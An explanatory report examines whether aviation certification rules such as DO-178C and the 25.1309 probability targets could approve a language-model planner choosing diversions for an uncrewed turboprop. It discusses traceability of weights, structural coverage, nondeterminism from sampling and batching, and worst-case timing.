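# Can airworthiness certification accommodate language-model planners in aircraft autonomy?

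## How aircraft are certified, and what a language-model planner would do in one

Airworthiness certification is the process by which an aviation authority decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly. The manufacturer produces the evidence, and the authority judges whether it is sufficient. For software, much of that evidence consists of documents that trace each piece of code to a written requirement. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learn their behaviour from text. Engineers have begun to use them to decide what an aircraft should do next, while conventional software flies it. Whether an authority could approve an aircraft with such a planner depends on what the rules require and how much harm a bad plan could do.

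### Type certificates, rules and means of compliance

An aviation authority approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design. The most relevant authorities are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The FAA's *Type Certification* (2017), an order to FAA staff, gives the procedure for new aircraft, engines and propellers and for changes to them. Most small drones don't go through this process, because authorities usually approve the operation (where the drone flies, and over whom) rather than the design.

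Each project has its own certification basis, the set of rules that its design must meet. A modified aircraft needs one too. An order from the FAA (2017) explains how to set the basis for a maker's alteration to an approved type, and when the alteration is extensive enough to require a new certificate. A planner could well be introduced through such an alteration, as new equipment in an old turboprop.

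The central rule for the systems of a large aeroplane is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which requires in essence that the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, publish means of compliance, which are methods they will accept as showing that a design meets a rule. For software, the accepted method is to follow DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA that the European body EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Neither authority makes it compulsory. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means". EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) lets an applicant propose an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the product in question. A component that does not fit DO-178C can therefore still be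 certified, but its maker has to persuade the authority that another method is equally good, which in practice is much harder than following a standard that everyone knows.

### From a function to its software

Design work proceeds from what the aircraft must do down to the individual pieces of software and hardware ("items") that do it. It begins with a functional hazard assessment, which The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, defines in its glossary of certification terms as identifying each function on board and the potential consequences of its loss or malfunction. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (2023) covers this assessment and the later analyses that check whether the finished design meets its safety targets. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers system development,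 in which engineers validate that the requirements are the right ones and verify that the design meets them. It refers readers to DO-178C for software items and DO-254 for electronic hardware items.

For example, the hazard assessment finds that losing all electrical power in cloud at night could cause the aircraft to crash. The safety assessment therefore requires that no single fault can disable both generators. System engineers turn this into requirements for separate wiring and separate control units. The software in each unit then gets its own requirements, including how rigorously it must be developed.

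Certification requirements depend on how severe the effects of a failure could be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular that accompanies section 25.1309, sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and sets a permitted frequency for each. The last column of the table below shows the development assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorously engineers must develop a function or item whose failure could cause a condition in that class.

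| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour, large aeroplanes | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins; a little more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less (applicants need not prove it) | D |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
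| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; a few serious or fatal injuries; an overloaded crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

Engineers calculate the average across the fleet, dividing the number of times they predict the condition will occur in the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. A type with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, would log 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences of any one catastrophic condition is 0.09, which fits the FAA's qualitative standard that the condition should not be expected to occur in the life of the type.

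The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, giving 10⁻⁹ for each. For the smallest aeroplanes, the same reasoning starts from a worse accident record. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E*, a circular of 2011, takes one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, attributes a tenth to systems, assumes ten catastrophic conditions and arrives at 10⁻⁶. The targets are stricter for heavier types. A turboprop above 6,000 pounds typically has a target of 10⁻⁸ for catastrophic conditions and needs DAL B for the primary system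 involved. In the commuter category, the requirements are 10⁻⁹ and DAL A, as for large aeroplanes. The target for a planner can therefore differ a hundredfold or more depending on the aeroplane that carries it.

Besides meeting the probability target, a large aeroplane must have no single failure that would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Failures in two copies of a language model that read the same weather report would presumably count as a single failure. If service history indicates that a failure condition can occur, it does not qualify as "extremely improbable" under the rule, even if its calculated probability is 10⁻⁹.

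Probabilities of this sort suit parts that break or wear out. A programming mistake is different because it is present in every copy from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers used to find such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, but the FAA explains that for complex systems this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system could be in, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Development assurance replaces exhaustive testing with planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The DAL sets how much of that work the applicant must do. The applicant then argues from the quality of the work and does not assign the software a failure rate. Much of the difficulty with language models starts when the way a component was developed can't justify trust in it.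 The applicant then needs another basis for trust, and measured reliability is the obvious candidate.

### Where a language-model planner sits

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. Given a prompt, the model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. In a language-model planner, the prompt contains a goal and a description of the situation, and the reply contains a sequence of steps for the aircraft.

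*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a working drone system in which a language model chooses commands and an autopilot carries out the low-level control. The model interprets a request in plain language and chooses commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point" on a timescale of seconds. It computes no trajectories, and its only information about the aircraft comes from the telemetry it requests. The autopilot estimates where the aircraft is and stabilises it hundreds of times a second. Between the two, an executive layer puts the steps in order and checks that each has finished. On some flights the model also does this job, command by command, while on others it submits a whole plan in one call and ordinary software executes it.

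Because the autopilot controls the flight, the aircraft keeps flying level if the planner takes ten seconds to reply. A bad reply is more dangerous, because the autopilot will fly the aircraft smoothly and accurately to the wrong place. Where the model runs matters less, since its output decides what the aircraft does next in either case, and that makes it a certification problem. Ramos Silva and Burke ran their models on the ground or in their providers' data centres. They note that a model on board would not need the network link, but it would use payload and power and have to be smaller.

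Language models have other uses in aviation that do not raise the same problem, because people can check the output before any aircraft depends on it. One is writing avionics code. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) examines how well such code complies with MISRA C++, a set of rules for using C++ in critical systems. Another is preparing regulatory documents, for which Stoppa (2025) proposes a framework in *AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems*. According to a paper that EASA (2026) presented to the Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, a tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on its output unchecked. These uses are outside the scope of this report, which concerns planners used in flight,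 when there is little time to check the output and often nobody to do it.

### A generator failure at night

Suppose a twin-engined cargo turboprop is flying at night with nobody on board. A supervisor on the ground is monitoring it and several other aircraft. One of its two generators fails, and the other can power the essential equipment but not the full ice protection. The nearest airport has a short, wet runway. A better airport is forty minutes farther, beyond an area of forecast icing. The planner reads the fault messages, the weather and the fuel state, chooses where to divert, and issues the steps for the conventional flight software to carry out.

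Regulators are already planning for such an operation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment draft guidance on artificial intelligence that extends to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be present remotely or not at all.

A functional hazard assessment of the diversion choice would cover at least two failures. In the first, the planner produces nothing. If the supervisor learns of this at once and picks an airport, the effect may be no worse than minor; the FAA's example of a minor condition is the extra work of a routine change of flight plan. In the second, the planner produces a confident plan for a runway on which the aircraft cannot stop, and nobody notices. A condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing normally counts as catastrophic. The definitions assume people on board, so it is less clear how an authority would grade the loss of an empty freighter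 over open country. The same planner can therefore face almost no requirement or the most severe one, depending on who, if anyone, catches its mistakes.

The applicant will want to argue that the supervisor will catch the planner's mistakes. The FAA allows credit for action by a flight crew if the applicant verifies that the system gives the necessary warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. A warning light for a failed generator easily meets these conditions. But a plausible but mistaken diversion triggers no warning light, and a supervisor watching several aircraft would have to rework the problem to find the mistake.

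When a pilot chooses the diversion airport, nobody assigns a failure probability to the pilot's judgement, and the FAA says that quantitative assessment of crew error is not currently feasible. Certification handles the pilot through workload, training and procedures. If a machine makes the choice, the decision becomes an aircraft function with a failure condition, a probability target and a DAL. A planner that chose as well as a good captain might still miss that target, which no captain has to meet. One argument for the stricter treatment is that every aircraft in the fleet would carry the same planner, and therefore the same flaws, whereas a captain's mistakes are limited to that captain's flights.

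### The argument that such a planner cannot be certified

An applicant can justify trust in a component in broadly three ways: by how its makers developed it, by its test record, and by how the rest of the design protects against its mistakes. The argument against certification is meant to rule out all three, because an applicant could build a case on any one that remained. If the argument's five premises hold, no authority could approve a language-model planner for any decision in which a wrong answer might cause the loss of the aircraft. The conclusion is limited to such decisions because a planner whose worst mistake had no effect on safety would face no probability target.

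1. Software assurance needs traceable requirements, and a language model does not have them. Under DO-178C, engineers must be able to follow each requirement down into the code and back again. In a neural network the nearest thing to source code is the training process and the weights, and the requirements document, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out, specifies neither of them. EASA makes the point more mildly: a written hierarchy of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour.

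2. Software assurance needs determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so a fixed model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* concludes that repeating a test cannot then verify that the behaviour is unambiguous. The Air Current notes, on the other hand, that a "frozen" model, one that has stopped learning, may be deterministic on suitable hardware, so a good deal hangs on what exactly the word has to cover.

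3. The new guidance for machine learning does not reach language models. SAE and EUROCAE are writing a standard for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324, which according to Ramos Silva and Burke was still a draft in November 2026. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. EASA's 2026 draft does discuss language models, though on terms so narrow that a defender of this premise can count it as support.

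4. Testing cannot show the required reliability. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to log a billion hours. Even for small aeroplanes, with their easier targets, the FAA considers the usual certification flight tests too small a sample for probability values.

5. A monitor cannot make up the difference. Engineers can surround an untrusted function with a trusted one that watches it and hands over to a simple recovery function, such as holding or landing, before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. This arrangement, runtime assurance, works well when the limit is a line on a map or a minimum altitude. The choice of a diversion airport is harder to fence in. A simple monitor can reject a runway that is too short for the turboprop, but to know that the longer one beyond the icing is the worse choice it would have to weigh ice, electrical load and distance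 together, and a monitor able to do that reliably would leave little reason to carry the planner.

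## What DO-178C asks of software, and what a language model can supply

The first premise is that software assurance needs traceable requirements and that a language model does not have them. Whether that rules out a planner depends on the part of the planner in question and on how much harm its failure could do. DO-178C treats a program differently from its data and requires far less of software whose failure has only a minor effect.

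### From requirement to object code

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, which are statements that the applicant must show to be true of the software or of how engineers developed it. Development starts from the system requirements, which come from the safety process, outside the software team. Software engineers turn these into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler translates it into the executable object code that runs on the aircraft. At every step, engineers check the new item against the one it came from and record the link in both directions.

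In the turboprop with the failed generator, a conventional diversion program might start from a system requirement to propose only airports where the aircraft can stop. A high-level requirement would be to compare landing distance with runway length, and a low-level requirement would give the formula, the units and the allowance for a wet surface. An auditor who finds the number 1.15 in the source code could then trace it to the wet-runway rule.

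*Explicate ’78*, by the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018), reconstructs the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit. Its central inference is that software is acceptably safe because it meets its requirements. This is valid only if the requirements include everything needed for safety, which a separate safety process is supposed to ensure. If the requirements are bad, engineers can follow the standard and still produce unsafe software. This is a problem for language-model planners, apart from any difficulty in inspecting their weights, because their appeal is that they can handle situations for which nobody has written a complete rule. If engineers could write the full rule for choosing a diversion airport, they could program it directly and would not need the model.

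The number of objectives depends on the DAL, which DO-178C calls the software level. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, a supplier of test tools for avionics software.

| Level | Objectives | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision |
| B | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | Statement |
| D | 26 | None |
| E | 0 | None |

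The biggest step is from Level D to Level C, which adds low-level requirements, checks on the source code and the first coverage measurement. Level B adds seven objectives and requires someone other than the author to do more of the checks. Level A adds only two objectives, the strictest coverage measure and extra verification of any object code the compiler generated without a counterpart in the source.

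Tables of this kind often include a column of failure rates, and the one from Rapita Systems puts one failure in a billion hours beside Level A. That figure applies to the catastrophic failure condition of the whole system, so the many people in the industry who use it to describe Level A software are wrong. DO-178C warns safety assessors not to read a failure rate into a software level. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that there is no agreed way to calculate how often a design error will cause a failure. Nobody has therefore demonstrated 10⁻⁹ per hour for conventional Level A software, and an authority could not reject a language model on the ground that it alone lacks that figure. This helps the applicant less than it might seem, because a conventional supplier offers evidence on 71 objectives instead of a failure rate, and the supplier of a planner has to offer something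 in place of both the rate and that evidence.

### How much of the code the tests reach

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that never ran. That code may point to a missing test or requirement, or it may be code that nobody asked for. Finding unrequested code is much of the purpose of measuring coverage, since tests written from requirements cannot reveal a function that no requirement mentions. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* notes that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function.

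The three measures differ in how closely they examine a decision. Suppose the diversion program accepts an airport only if the runway is long enough, the route is clear of icing and there is enough fuel.

| Test | Runway long enough | Route clear of icing | Fuel sufficient | Airport accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
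| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, which test 1 alone can achieve. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, so tests 1 and 2 are enough. If the programmer forgot the fuel check, tests 1 and 2 would still pass, and only test 4 would expose the mistake. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires all four tests, because they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

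Testing every combination would take only eight tests here, but the number doubles with each added condition. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) report in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the software of five avionics units contained two expressions with 36 or more conditions. Exhaustive testing of 36 independent conditions would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests. This compromise works because the logic of conventional software is in its decisions, which tests can exercise.

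### The program and the weights

A language model on an aircraft would consist of an inference program and a file of weights. The program splits the prompt into word fragments, multiplies lists of numbers by the weights in each layer, and computes a score for every fragment that could come next. This is all ordinary arithmetic, so engineers can write a requirement for each operation, trace it to a few lines of code and test it. In principle, they could take the program to Level A.

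The hardware is a greater obstacle than the code. Language models usually run on graphics processors, and Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, point out that existing certification guidance for these processors covers only their use in cockpit displays. They add that processors with many cores are a certification problem whatever software they run. These are difficult engineering problems unrelated to machine learning.

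Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at Xwing, a company working on autonomous flight, wrote in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that a network's trained parameters, or weights, matter at least as much as the code that processes them. No engineer chose any of the weights to meet a requirement, and nobody can point to the ones that hold the wet-runway rule. Gariel and colleagues propose tracing the history of the weights instead, by linking requirements, training data, training process and test results. An auditor could then find out where a weight came from, but would still not know what it does.

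Model weights seem to fit DO-178C's category of parameter data item, which is a file that changes what the software does without changing its object code, such as a configuration table or a database. The applicant must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is manageable for a table of runway lengths, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for the weights of a large network. A low assurance level does not remove the difficulty, since Holloway and Graydon list the correctness and completeness of parameter data among the objectives that already apply at Level D. The standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every prompt would fall under the same rule, because they are a text file that alters the software's behaviour. An engineer can read every sentence of them without knowing everything the model will do in response.

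*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests extending DO-200B, the standard for handling aeronautical data, to the data used in machine learning. This could help developers manage training data, but the weights would remain as hard to interpret as before.

Coverage fails in a different way, because a language model passes the test too easily. The inference program has few branches and performs the same multiplications whatever the prompt contains. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment on neural networks in which one randomly chosen test input exercised all of the code. A planner's inference program would behave similarly, running nearly all the same code for a recipe request as for a diversion in icing. An applicant could therefore report complete coverage, perhaps even complete MC/DC, and have learned almost nothing about the plans.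 Coverage analysis would also miss unintended functions, of which a general-purpose language model has many. It may be able to translate Latin and write sonnets, which no aircraft requirement mentions, but these abilities would not show up as unexecuted code.

The first premise therefore holds for the weights but not for the program that runs them. This distinction is not enough to certify the planner at the higher levels, because an inference program that met Level A would still output a bad plan if the weights produced one.

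### Copying a trained model onto an aircraft computer

Developers train a model on a different kind of computer from the one that runs it on the aircraft. Differences in rounding, the order of additions and the choice of compiler can change the results slightly, so evidence gathered on the training computer may not hold on the aircraft's. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, presents a method for solving this problem.

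They call the implementation faithful if it still passes every performance check that the trained model passed. The designer first sets a limit for each measure of error. Whatever room the trained model leaves below that limit becomes the allowance for differences introduced by the aircraft computer. For the largest single error the reasoning is short:

largest error on the aircraft ≤ largest error in training + largest difference between the two versions

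One test case was a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error was 0.55 on a scale where the designer allowed 1.0, so another version of the network could differ from the original by about 0.44 without exceeding the limit. Other measures were stricter, and the tightest allowed a difference of 0.008. On 4,288 samples, the version on an embedded processor differed from the original by at most 0.0000007. Versions with coarser numbers did worse. A 16-bit format with good precision passed, but a second 16-bit format and the 10-bit and 12-bit versions failed. Results were broadly similar for a second network, which computes loads on the aircraft.

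Valot and colleagues also define four levels of detail for describing a model, from pure mathematics, through the number format and the exact order of operations, to the way the hardware carries them out. At the last level, the two versions agree to the final bit. They consider this hard to achieve, and their method is designed to avoid it. Even with small networks, they always had to adjust the exported model before a code generator would accept it, and they had to redraw the weight estimator's design by hand.

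The allowance is harder to set for a language model. Both of their networks produce a single number, which a small numerical difference changes only slightly. A language model picks a text fragment by comparing scores, hundreds of times in one plan, and each choice affects all the later ones. If two fragments are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can reverse the choice and change the rest of the plan. A model small enough to carry on board would probably also use low-precision numbers to save memory, and the weight estimator began to fail at low precision. It would be safer to repeat the whole verification on the aircraft computer, an option that Valot and colleagues mention but set aside as extreme. Even a perfect copy keeps the original's mistakes, so the method can only preserve evidence that a model works after someone has obtained it.

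### Why the proposals start at Level D

SAE International's "statement of concerns", *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), reviews existing standards for compatibility with machine learning and outlines what a new standard, ARP6983/ED-324, would have to provide. Dmitriev and colleagues observe that the review identified gaps but did not work through the individual objectives. They do this for Level D to examine what a developer could do without waiting for new rules.

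The paper's solution is to train the network during system development and hand it to the software team as a design model, which counts as a set of low-level requirements. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, offers a precedent. The objectives for low-level requirements, source code and structural coverage do not apply at Level D, so the network does not have to meet the objectives it would fail. The argument would not have worked if the paper had classed the weights as parameter data, because the objectives for parameter data do apply at Level D.

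Level D still requires substantial work. Engineers must write high-level requirements in ordinary language and show that they are accurate, consistent and traceable to the system requirements. They must test the finished software against each high-level requirement on the target computer, using normal and abnormal inputs. Level D also requires configuration management and quality assurance. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet every applicable objective by standard methods, provided the network learned from labelled examples and does not change in service.

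A frozen language-model planner could follow part of the same route. The first difficulty would be writing the high-level requirements. An engineer can test "detect a runway sign at 10 to 16 metres", but not "choose a suitable airport" until somebody defines "suitable". There is also no obvious limit to the abnormal inputs that a planner reading free text could receive. The most important obstacle is that Level D is available only if the worst effect of the planner's failure is minor. The diversion choice would qualify only if something else in the design reliably prevented the aircraft from flying a bad plan.

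Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, tried to get one level higher. Their system recognises airport signs through a camera and could warn the crew, or brake automatically, before the aircraft crosses a holding position without permission, a use they assigned to Level C. Two different networks examine each image, and a conventional monitor suppresses the output if they disagree about the type of sign or if their outlines of it overlap too little. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network can stay at Level D while the whole system reaches Level C, because a dangerous error would have to occur in both networks at once.

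The researchers put much of their effort into keeping the networks independent. They had different people build the networks in different programming languages and train them on images from different flight simulators. They also treated the datasets as requirements and tagged each image, so that an auditor could trace it to a stated airport, weather condition, time of day or viewing distance. This is the most convincing of the published proposals, because it gives people tagged images to inspect in place of the missing trace through the weights. It has only been demonstrated on simulated images, and the researchers left the version for fully autonomous taxiing, at Level A or B, to future work.

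Two language models could check each other's plans in the same way, but their independence would be doubtful. Dmitriev and colleagues identify shared training data as an important source of common errors, and the large commercial models have all learned from much the same public text. Plans are also harder to compare, because two good diversion plans may name different airports, whereas two outlines of the same sign should overlap. Dmitriev and colleagues set the monitor's threshold so that the system would be available more than 95 percent of the time. Crews can tolerate occasional gaps in sign detection, but a planner that was unavailable in one emergency out of twenty would need a dependable backup.

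A third proposal is to score compliance. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air 74.7 out of 100, which they call moderate assurance and consider sufficient for Level D. Verification scored 90, but quality assurance scored only 52.5 and configuration management 61.5, partly because the project had no structured way of handling updates after certification. The 2022 paper found that machine learning causes no special difficulty in these two areas, so the low marks reflect unfinished work more than any limit of the technology. Averaging the scores is a more serious flaw, because DO-178C does not let good test results make up for poor control of updates. An authority would have little reason to accept a total that allows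 this.

### Other routes the standard allows

Most aircraft makers would buy a language model and adapt it, but DO-178C's provisions for off-the-shelf software hold it to the same objectives as any other software. Where the supplier's records fall short, the applicant has to supply what is missing. The developer of a general-purpose model never wrote requirements for a task such as diverting a turboprop, and nobody can reconstruct them from the weights.

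An applicant may offer service history as evidence if changes to the software were controlled during that time, users reliably reported problems, and the conditions of use resembled those on the aircraft. Chatbot use meets none of these conditions well, because developers replace their models often, users seldom report bad answers, and the conditions differ from those on an aircraft. A planner with fixed weights could build up a better record by running on cargo flights, with no control over the aircraft, while engineers compared its plans with what the crews did. The number of flights needed would depend on the level of reliability the applicant had to demonstrate.

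The supplement DO-333 lets an applicant use mathematical proof in place of some reviews and tests. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recounts how Katz and colleagues used proof to verify safety properties of a neural network built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It also explains that the computation needed grows so quickly with the size of the network that exact proof becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Language models are vastly larger. A proof also needs a precise statement to prove, and while a formula can define a safe response to an intruder at a given distance and bearing, it can't define a sensible reading of a weather report and three fault messages. DO-333 is more useful for the conventional software around a planner, such as a program that checks each plan before the autopilot receives it.

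The last of these openings, alternative methods, is the widest and the most likely to help a language model. Holloway and Graydon stress that the activities DO-178C describes are suggestions, and an applicant may propose others. Like a wholly different means of compliance, these must give equivalent assurance. But Holloway and Graydon found that, for most objectives, neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why meeting them is enough, which makes it hard to prove that a substitute is equivalent. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary but could not agree on the reasons.

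Structural coverage is one of the few DO-178C objectives whose purpose is on record. A large part of that purpose is to show that the software has no unintended functions. An applicant with a language model therefore knows what a substitute for structural coverage must achieve, but this is the hardest thing to show for a general-purpose model.

Holloway and Graydon thought it feasible to replace DO-178C's objectives with an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. At the time, the FAA was drafting a short set of "overarching properties" as an optional route to approval. One of these, innocuity, suits a planner better than structural coverage does, because it allows behaviour that nobody required as long as that behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety. A planner could therefore keep abilities it doesn't need for flying, such as knowledge of Latin, but the applicant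 would have to show what stops a bad plan from reaching the autopilot.

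## What "nondeterministic" means, and which kinds matter for certification

The second premise is that software assurance needs determinism and that language models lack it. Much of the industry assumes the second part. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the committee drafting ED-324, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that other avionics software does not have. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines determinism as the ability to produce a predictable outcome repeatably and in a specific period of time.

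That definition contains three properties. People who call language models nondeterministic often mean a fourth, that a trivial change in the question can change the answer. A planner can have some of these properties without the others.

| Property | What it would mean for the turboprop's planner |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same fault messages, weather and fuel state always produce the same plan |
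| Bounded timing | The plan always arrives within a stated time |
| Stability | A small change in the wording of a report, or in a sensor value, makes only a small change to the plan |
| Predictability | An engineer can tell from the specification, without running the model, which plans it may produce |

### Sampling and temperature

The program that runs a language model turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens (words or word fragments) into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

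probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Suppose a model is choosing between only two airports, with scores of 2 and 1. It names the first airport 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. At zero, the program skips the random draw and picks the airport with the higher score. An engineer who wants to keep the draw can instead fix the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, fixing the seed removes the randomness of sampling but leaves any variation in the scores.

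A language model can complete an emergency procedure on one run and fail it on the next. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated light-aircraft cockpit, running each task three times. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded on 72.6 percent of all runs, but it succeeded on all three runs for only 53.4 percent of the tasks. These figures imply that at least 21 of the 73 tasks had both a successful run and a failed one. The simulated cockpit always responds to the same actions in the same way, so the variation came from the models or the servers that ran them.

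### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the highest-scoring next token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but on ordinary servers it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

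The variation starts with rounding. A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 has two possible answers:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum, 1,004, rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,004 again, which rounds to **1,000**.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to **1,010**.

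In a real model such differences are tiny, but they can tip a near tie, which is presumably how "Queens" became "New York City".

A language model's output can vary because the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers changes with the number of users' requests the server handles together in a batch, which depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When the batch holds one request, the chip splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch holds four, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The variation is often attributed instead to the chip's many processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not what happens when a language model runs. Repeating the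 same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

The effect of batching on a model's output is erratic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a prompt gave the same answer when run alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. In a batch of eight copies, the answer changed at the 58th token.

The remedy is batch-invariant inference, in which the program adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. A planner on board an aircraft might not need it, because nobody else is using the computer. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that standard routines produce bit-identical outputs if the batch always has the same shape. A planner in a provider's data centre is more likely to need the remedy, because the applicant doesn't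 control how busy the servers are.

Besides batching, results can also vary when a server splits a long prompt into pieces of different sizes or reuses stored results from an earlier prompt. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, in four configurations. Three of the four passed every test with a Llama model, but all four showed mismatches in every category of test with a Gemma model. They then built their own engine, with a machine-checked proof that none of these choices can affect the scores. The engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for an engine of about 14,000, and assumes that the compiler is correct.

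An applicant could offer a proof of repeatability under DO-333. Repeatability is easy to state precisely, unlike the quality of a diversion plan, because it only requires that the program always give the same output for the same input.

The slowdown from making answers repeatable has shrunk quickly. In the 2025 experiments, a batch of 1,000 requests that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with batch-invariant routines, and 42 after some improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 percent drop in a server's output when one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer. By November 2026, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had reduced the slowdown to between 4 and 17 percent more time per token, while the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. A plan that normally takes ten seconds to generate would then take less than twelve, which hardly matters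 to an aircraft on autopilot.

Each of these guarantees applies to only one combination of hardware and software. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes of chip, numerical format or software version. This restriction would be inconvenient for a chatbot company, but it matters less for aircraft because certification already fixes the configuration of their equipment.

### How long a plan can take

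Engineers need to know the worst-case execution time of avionics software, which is the longest it can take to run on the aircraft's computer. For a language model, the limit has three parts:

longest total time = time to read the prompt + maximum number of tokens × longest time per token

The number of tokens is the difficult part because the model writes until it produces an end marker, and nobody can work out from the prompt when that will be. A token cap solves this by stopping the model after a set number of tokens. If reading the prompt takes at most one second, each token takes at most 30 milliseconds and the cap is 500 tokens, the reply takes at most 16 seconds.

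Each new token takes slightly longer to generate as the text grows, so an applicant should measure the time per token at the full length the cap allows. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) describes a small model running on an embedded computer with a deadline of 27 milliseconds for each token. The slowdown raised the share of missed deadlines from 0.83 percent for the first 500 tokens to 9.9 percent for tokens 1,501 to 2,000.

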